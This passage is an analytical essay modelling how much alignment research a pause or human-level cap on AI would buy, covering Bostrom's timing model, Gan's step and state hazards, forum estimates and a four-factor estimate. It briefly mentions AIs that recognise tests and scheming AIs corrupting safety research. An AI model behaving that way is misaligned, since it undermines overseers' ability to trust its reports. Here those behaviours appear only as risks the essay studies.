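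The commenter gave two other reasons to expect rising returns. First, people might enhance human intelligence during a long pause, making each new generation of researchers faster than the last. That would take decades, so it hardly affects a cap of about five years. Second, humanity might eventually understand the problem well enough to make a good decision about AI, and the last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable. Humanity could reach that point under a short cap, though nobody knows how close it is.

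### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if waiting makes it safer. It considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so each year of delay means many deaths that superintelligence could have prevented.

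In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, which corresponds to a death rate m₀ of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year. With *d* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to wait is

best wait = ln[p₀(m₀ + *d*) / (m₀ − m₁)] / *d*.

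Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *d*). Below that level, the people who die during another year outweigh the lives that another year of safety work would be expected to save. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
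| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

It is best to wait longest when safety progress is moderately slow. If progress is fast, people finish quickly, and if it is negligible, waiting gains them almost nothing.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work progresses at a constant speed. He splits the timeline at the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is first ready to deploy. In Phase 1, before that point, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over, so he expects moderate progress. In Phase 2, they can study the real system, test how it fails and use it to speed up their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers use up the easier ideas.

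- **Phase 2a** lasts weeks or months, with very rapid progress.
- **Phase 2b** lasts about a year, with fast progress.
- **Phase 2c** lasts several years, with progress back to about the speed of Phase 1.
- **Phase 2d** has no end, and progress is very slow because only fundamental research remains.

The rates below are illustrative, not his, and assume a starting risk of 50% when AGI is ready. The last column applies the stopping rule from his simple model.

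| Phase | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end | Keep waiting while risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 90% | 28% | 1% |
| 2b | 1 year | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| 2c | 5 years | 10% | 8% | 19% |

The best pause here is 15 months. It removes 36 points of risk, and the next five years would remove only six more. If the yearly cut in 2c were 20% instead of 10%, it would be worth waiting another 1.6 years. Bostrom's own version also discounts the future, assumes that life after a successful launch is better, and allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. The best pause in it is often months or a few years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios it is even worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner.

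His recommended length depends heavily on counting only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in risk, as he himself showed in 2003. The shape of his risk curve, which falls steeply and then flattens, is more useful for estimating the value of a cap. He gives plausible reasons for that shape but no measurements.

It also only partly fits a human-level cap. Researchers should make rapid gains on problems that appear in an expert-level AI, but they would still be in something like Phase 1 on problems that appear only above human level. A cap might therefore reduce risk quickly at first, as researchers solve the first group of problems, and then more slowly as they work on the second.

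### Lower risk through better information

Research can also reduce risk by showing people when not to launch. Bostrom models this with safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose a system's true risk is either 10% or 80%, with equal probability, so the average is 45%. The system passes a test 90% of the time if its risk is 10%, and 20% of the time if its risk is 80%. After one pass, the chance that its risk is 10% rises from 50% to 82%, and the average risk falls to 23%, although the system itself has not changed.

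The tests help only if people delay the launch when a system fails. The best policy in this version of the model launches early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures, so no single pause length is best. The model leaves out AIs that recognise when they are being tested, whose passes would be much weaker evidence.

### The danger of standing still

The only downside of waiting considered so far is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. A human-level cap could also be dangerous in itself, because many expert-level AIs would be running the whole time. Gan (2026) separates two sources of danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a distinction Bostrom introduced in 2014.

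- **Step hazard** comes from advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes.
- **State hazard** comes from having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up with every month that the model runs.

Gan compares this to a mountain climb, with one danger for each stretch climbed and another for each day spent high up. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Safety research lowers both. In his formula, the chance of catastrophe per month is

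hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of capability growth) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Hazards add up over time, and a total of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A total of 1.386, for example, corresponds to 75%.

That 75% is the AI Futures Project's figure for an 18-month full-speed run from an AI that fully automates coding to one that dominates top experts. The project also thinks that outside assessors and a government limit on risk could cut it to about 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and infers that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months therefore multiply later hazard by 0.356, which lowers it from 1.386 (equivalent to 75%) to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The total of 0.511 corresponds to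 40%.

### When a pause raises the risk

In the same scenario, a 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk of catastrophe. This holds only if safety research produces no knowledge, so that the pause changes only the timing.

Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so when the company resumes, it moves through the later stages faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause at the very start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even though nobody has learned anything. Later pauses remove about the same amount but add more hazard during the wait, because the model in use is more dangerous. Pauses that start after month 12.8 add more hazard than they remove.

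This assumes that moving through a stage twice as fast doesn't make the step more dangerous. If hurried steps are much riskier, even the early pause could do harm. Bostrom lists the same worry among the ways a pause could backfire.

If safety research works, extending the pause by another month remains worthwhile until a later date. These dates assume that development resumes at its old pace after the pause.

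| Use of computing power during the pause | Month after which pausing adds risk |
|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 15.9 |
| Safety research also gets the half normally used for capabilities | 16.7 |

With the last of these arrangements, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. This seems to contradict Bostrom's preference for a late pause. Gan tests which changes would favor a later start. Making safety research three times as productive by the end of the period doesn't move the best starting date. Assuming that half of early safety knowledge becomes obsolete moves it only to month 2. With both changes, the best start is month 9, and the pause leaves a 27% risk instead of the 30% from pausing at once. Bostrom's windfall would be a larger and more sudden jump in productivity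 than this threefold increase, which could justify waiting longer.

The scenario is most troubling for a human-level cap at month 18, when AI reaches top-expert level. The state hazard is then 0.6 a month, even after the safety research done at full speed, so holding AI at that level would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month alone. Gan's main calculation leaves out this risk because it stops counting danger once AI reaches that level.

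The 0.6 depends on his assumption that half of all danger is state hazard, and nobody has measured the split. Kokotajlo's view that people could probably control expert-level AI amounts to a claim that state hazard is low. Supporters of a human-level cap have to believe something similar. Anyone who finds the 0.6 plausible should want to stop well before AI reaches the level of top experts, as MIRI does.

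A year of research under the cap lowers total risk only if it reduces the hazard of the jump to superintelligence by more than that year's state hazard. Suppose the jump carries a 50% risk, or 0.69 of hazard, and each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining hazard. The first year then removes 0.14, so it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe during that year is below about 13%. Once research has cut the risk of the jump to 10%, another year is worthwhile only if the cap's own yearly risk is below about 2%.

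### The number of halvings

Gan also calculates how much research would bring the danger under a fixed limit, which in his scenario is about 5% a month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would need to halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgement, one halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. At half that productivity, it would take about 34 months.

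The time needed is proportional to the number of halvings and inversely proportional to the productivity of safety research, the number people know least about. He concludes that governments can't promise limits on both danger and delay unless they can rule out very low productivity.

Slowing capability research can raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research makes no progress in the meantime. In one of his examples, the rules cut capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 7.7%, which stretches the 18 months to 30. With no safety progress, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

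### What people think a pause would be worth

Several people have estimated the value of a pause directly. The last column gives the yearly cut in risk that each estimate implies, assuming risk declines steadily.

| Who | Pause | Judged effect | Yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, as Gan reads its example | One year, early in the run-up to expert level | 75% down to 40% | 47% |
| A forum writer | Two years, well timed | Takeover risk down by about a half, or maybe a third | 29%, or 18% |
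| A sceptic in the same discussion | One year | No meaningful change to a 4% risk | About 0% |

Amodei gave no number for what his extra year or two would achieve.

The forum writer's case depends on when the pause starts and how fast AI would otherwise advance. He wants the pause to start when AIs can automate all safety-relevant work, and to stop only gains in general ability, so that companies could keep deploying AI and making it cheaper. Without a pause, he thinks, AI might go from expert level to far beyond it in less than a year. People might then have a few months to use expert-level AIs for alignment research, with perhaps 7% of the effort going to it. A two-year pause with 70% of the effort going to alignment would provide about ten times as much time and ten times the share of effort.

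With a returns parameter (λ) of 0.5, ten times the effort produces about three times the research per year, so the pause would produce about 32 times as much late-stage alignment research. If a 32-fold increase only halves the risk, each doubling removes about 13% of the remaining risk. His judgement therefore already implies that returns diminish steeply, or that much of the risk would remain whatever researchers did. Counting earlier research would make the increase smaller than 32-fold, though he doubts that enough of it would carry over to make much difference.

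The sceptic doubts that much productive safety research would happen during a pause. He thinks it depends on feedback from real products and applications, and that the theoretical work done so far is almost useless for making existing AI safe. A human-level cap addresses this objection, like Belrose's similar one, only for problems that appear in expert-level AI.

The two men's risk estimates are closer than they seem. The forum writer puts the chance of misaligned takeover at 30%, but thinks only a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone. With an 85% chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years, that gives about a 6% chance of extinction, compared with the sceptic's 4%. They mostly disagree about how bad takeover would be for the survivors, how fast AI would advance without a pause, and how much the extra research would achieve.

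### Management and the choice of AI

Another forum writer thinks the quality of the work matters more than the length of the pause. He would rather have one year under Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, than three years under the average head of an AI company. AIs would do most of the research, so progress would depend on how capable an AI the managers could safely trust and how well they understood its findings. He expects good management to make research more than ten times as fast as bad management. Making the pause ten times longer to get a similar gain would take immense political effort.

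He illustrated the managers' choice with invented numbers for three generations of AI. Each generation is twice as fast at research as the one before and five times as dangerous to run. The last two columns show what it would take to do 40 years of unaided human research.

| AI generation | Speed of research | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
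| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Newest | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

If a cap will reliably last four years, the slowest AI can do the same work as the faster ones with the least danger. If the cap might collapse after one year, the choice is harder, because the slowest AI would leave three quarters of the work undone. A longer cap can therefore lower risk without producing more research, by letting people use weaker AIs. The writer assumes that the generations differ only in research speed, so the estimates leave out discoveries that a weaker AI could never make.

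He listed several ways he could be wrong. Safety research might have to stay with human researchers because its results are harder to verify, or company heads might turn out to manage the research well. Someone who replied to him objected more basically that everybody would die soon after any pause of fixed length. This person valued a three-year pause at three times a one-year pause, only because people would live longer. On that view management hardly matters, because research under the pause would stay on the flat part of the threshold curve, never getting far enough to change the outcome.

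### From a judgement to a curve

Someone who has a view about one particular pause can turn it into a rule for others. With steady decline,

field-years per halving = useful field-years bought × ln 2 / ln(risk before / risk after).

Suppose someone thinks a two-year cap would provide three useful field-years and lower the risk from 30% to 15%. If each further halving also took three field-years, a cap that provided six would lower the risk to 7.5%. If returns diminished after the first halving, six might lower it only to 10%. If the person instead thought the two-year cap would lower the risk only to 20%, each halving would take 5.1 field-years at a constant rate, and six would lower the risk to 13%.

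Steady decline is a reasonable middle choice between diminishing returns and the rising returns that come from having many problems to solve. People who think success is already likely should use the flatter curve. People who think it very unlikely should use something closer to the threshold and expect little risk reduction from a cap that adds only a few useful field-years.

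## A full estimate worked through in three cases

The estimate multiplies four factors and subtracts the useful research that would have happened anyway. The inputs are illustrative judgements based on the evidence for each factor, not measurements.

| | Low | Middle | High | Evidence behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, years the cap holds | 1 | 4 | 8 | Collapse rates of arms agreements, adjusted for growing compute |
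| M, speed-up | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 times today's labour, with λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 |
| q, usable share | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Reviewers' error rates, and tests of fixes for known faults |
| r, relevant share | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Problems sorted by when they first appear |
| **D × M × q × r** | **0.09** | **6** | **115** | |
| Useful research without a cap | 0.045 | 0.75 | 7.2 | Half a year at human level |
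| **Field-years bought** | **0.045** | **5.25** | **108** | |

The low D of one year is shorter than the 2.5-year average calculated for a fragile cap, but the same assumptions give a 13% chance that the cap collapses within its first year. The middle q of 0.5 is roughly the average of 0.8 for testable work and 0.25 for conceptual work, with the research split evenly between them.

Gan's model, which makes different assumptions about safety research, gives a speed-up between the low and middle values of M. He assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. In his model, 20 times the usual share makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Extending his formula to 100 times the usual effort gives a speed-up of 5.5 times.

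Today's research has its own q and r, so the result of 5.25 does not mean five more years of research like the present one. If today's q and r were also 0.5 and 0.3, the field would do 0.15 useful field-years a year and would need 35 years to match the 5.25 from the cap.

### The half-year without a cap

The subtraction assumes that uncapped AI would spend half a year at about human level before surpassing it, with the same M, q and r as under a cap. Research done before AI reaches that level would happen either way, so it cancels out.

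Half a year fits one scenario with no international deal and a careful leading company. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of planning notes that accompany Plan A, describes a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months and uses most of that lead to pause for safety work. With one month at human level, the middle case yields 5.9 field-years, and with twelve it yields 4.5. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo considers three months too short. On the middle inputs, three months would produce less than 0.4 useful field-years.

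The gap could also be longer. According to *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, superintelligence will be years or months away once AI makes alignment research more than three times as fast. If AI would have stayed near human level for four years without a cap, a four-year cap would add no alignment research.

### Changing one input at a time

To find out which input matters most, a forecaster can move each one across its range while the others stay at their middle values.

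| Input | Range | Size of range | Field-years bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 to 8 years | 8-fold | 0.75 to 11.25 |
| M | 3 to 30 | 10-fold | 1.6 to 15.8 |
| q | 0.3 to 0.8 | 2.7-fold | 3.2 to 8.4 |
| r | 0.1 to 0.6 | 6-fold | 1.8 to 10.5 |

Varying M changes the result most, by about 14 field-years. Varying D changes it by fewer field-years but by a larger factor, because subtracting half a year from the cap's duration widens D's 8-fold range to 15-fold. The subtraction removes half the value of a one-year cap and a sixteenth of the value of an eight-year cap.

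The ranking depends on how wide the ranges are, and q looks least important partly because its range leaves out successful scheming. If scheming cut q to 0.04, the middle case would yield 0.4 field-years, and q would have a 20-fold range, the widest of the four. Someone who takes MIRI's objection to Plan A seriously should worry about q first.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Multiplying the four numbers assumes that each can change without affecting the others. The most direct link between them is through compute, which affects both D and M. The middle D of four years assumes that compute doubles every year, but the middle M stays at 10. If M grows with compute at a λ of 0.5, and each year is weighted by the chance that the cap is still in force, the total before the cuts for q and r is 98 field-years, compared with 40 from the simple product. After the cuts, 15 are useful. But if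 a fifth of the work can't go faster, the 98 falls to 17, of which 2.5 are useful. The 6 in the middle column is a compromise between those two results.

Taking D and M from different scenarios causes a larger error. Pairing an eight-year cap, which requires flat compute, with a workforce that doubles every year would give about 430 field-years before the cuts. When D and M come from the same scenario, the corresponding figures are 79 with flat compute and 200 with growing compute.

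M also depends on q, because people have to check the work. The roadmap predicts that beyond a certain capability level, smarter AIs would produce no more research, because they would have to be held back until people understood the results well enough to trust them. More careful checking would raise q and lower M, so a forecaster who assumes that both are high should explain where the extra reviewers come from.

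A similar conflict exists between M and r. Over four years, a programme that did only well-measured research, with an M of 30, a q of 0.8 and an r of 0.2, would produce 19 useful field-years. One that did only open-ended research on smarter systems, with an M of 2, a q of 0.25 and an r of 0.5, would produce one. If governments followed the formula literally, they would fund no open-ended research. That would be a terrible idea if one of the open-ended questions had to be answered before anyone could safely build a superintelligence.

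Some of the links are helpful. A government that spends more on alignment may raise both M and D, because matched safety research also prolonged the pause in Gan's model.

Other considerations weigh against the cap. Wei Dai's essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that some problems are so obscure that leaders might deploy an AI without noticing they were unsolved. Solving the problems leaders do understand can then have low or even negative value, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Under a cap, quick progress on visible faults might persuade governments to lift it early, in which case a higher M would mean a lower D.

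### When one problem makes the rest worthless

An r of 0.3 could mean that 30% of every batch of sound research helps with superhuman systems. It could also mean a 30% chance that all of the research helps and a 70% chance that one missing idea makes all of it useless. Both interpretations give an average of 5.25 field-years, but the reduction in risk differs between them.

If the risk starts at 50% and every ten useful field-years halve it, the cap lowers it to 35% in the first version. In the second, the cap has a 30% chance of yielding 17.5 field-years and otherwise yields none, so the average risk is 39%. Raising D or M would lower the risk much further in the first version but could never bring the average below 35% in the second, because the risk stays at 50% in 70% of cases.

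One possible missing idea is how to make AIs good at philosophy, so that people could trust their reasoning on questions that no experiment settles. In the online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default. It mainly hopes that many people working with roughly human-level AIs for many years will make progress on it. A forecaster who thinks they might not make progress should treat that possibility as a separate case, because including it in r would hide it.

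### Why the average is higher than the middle

Astronomers have long had trouble with a similar calculation, estimating how many civilisations in the galaxy we could detect. They usually multiply seven factors, such as the share of planets with life, using a single best guess for each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its toy example, the chance that a civilisation arises around any given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing the factors at random instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

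They also recombined astronomers' published guesses for the real factors. The average result was 53 million civilisations, but the median was 100. In 30% of the results, the expected number was below one.

The same exercise works for a cap. If each input is equally likely to have its low, middle or high value, independently of the others, there are 81 equally likely combinations.

| Summary of the 81 combinations | Field-years bought |
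|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 |
| All four inputs at their middle values | 5.25 |
| Average | 9.8 |

Only 21 of the combinations are above the average, and the best eight contribute more than half of it. Twenty-two combinations buy less than one field-year. The cap would buy less than the average about three times out of four. A forecaster who reported only the average would leave this out.

The average is higher because a product can rise much further than it can fall. Raising M from 10 to 30 adds 10.5 field-years to the middle case, while lowering it to 3 removes only 3.7, although both changes are roughly threefold. Gains multiply when several inputs are high at once, while several low inputs only bring the result closer to zero. The median is lower than the middle case because the low values of D and r are proportionally further from the middle than the high values are.

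The average is probably the wrong number to use, because later field-years are likely to reduce risk by less than earlier ones. If the risk starts at 50% and halves with every ten useful field-years, the first 50 cut it to under 2%, so the other 58 in the best combination can reduce it very little. Putting the average of 9.8 field-years into that curve gives a risk of 25%, but calculating the risk for each of the 81 combinations and then averaging gives 34%. Forecasters should therefore convert each combination to a risk before averaging.

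The estimate treats the inputs as independent, which is a simplification. If favorable values tended to occur together, extreme results would be more common and the average would be even further from the median. Trade-offs between inputs, such as the one between M and r, would bring the average and median closer together.

### Mistakes and how to spot them

Four mistakes are common enough to check for in any finished estimate. The second column shows how each would change the middle case, whose correct value is 5.25.

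| Mistake | Field-years bought | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting copies as progress (M of 100) | 52.5 | Doubling the number of AIs doubles the answer |
| Counting papers as sound results (q of 1) | 10.5 | Worse reviewers would not change the answer |
| Treating all alignment work as relevant to superintelligence (r of 1) | 17.5 | Polishing today's chatbots counts for as much as studying smarter systems |
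| Forgetting the no-cap comparison | 6 | A cap of six months still appears to buy something |
| All four at once | 400 | |

Counting copies causes the largest error, and the error grows with the workforce. Astral Codex Ten mentions "tens of billions of researcher-years." If the figure is 20 billion, spread over ten years, then dividing by 1,000 researcher-years per field-year gives 20 million field-years. But that workforce would be two million times the size of today's field, and at a λ of 0.5 it would do research only about 1,400 times as fast, producing about 14,000 field-years in the decade. At a λ of 0.25 it would produce about 380. Both results are still large, but the second is more than 50,000 times smaller than 20 million.

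Counting papers as results only doubles the estimate in the middle case because half of that work is testable. The same mistake would quadruple the estimate for conceptual research alone, where q is 0.25.

Leaving out the comparison adds less than one field-year to the results in the table, but that is enough to double the low case. For anyone who expects slow progress from human level to superintelligence, it could be the largest mistake in the estimate.

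Careful forecasters are more likely to make the opposite error and deduct the same loss twice. For example, the λ behind an M of 10 may already allow for bottlenecks. Cutting M to 3.6 because a fifth of the work can't speed up would then wrongly lower the middle case from 5.25 field-years to 1.9. The easiest way to avoid this is to write down which losses each input already accounts for before multiplying.
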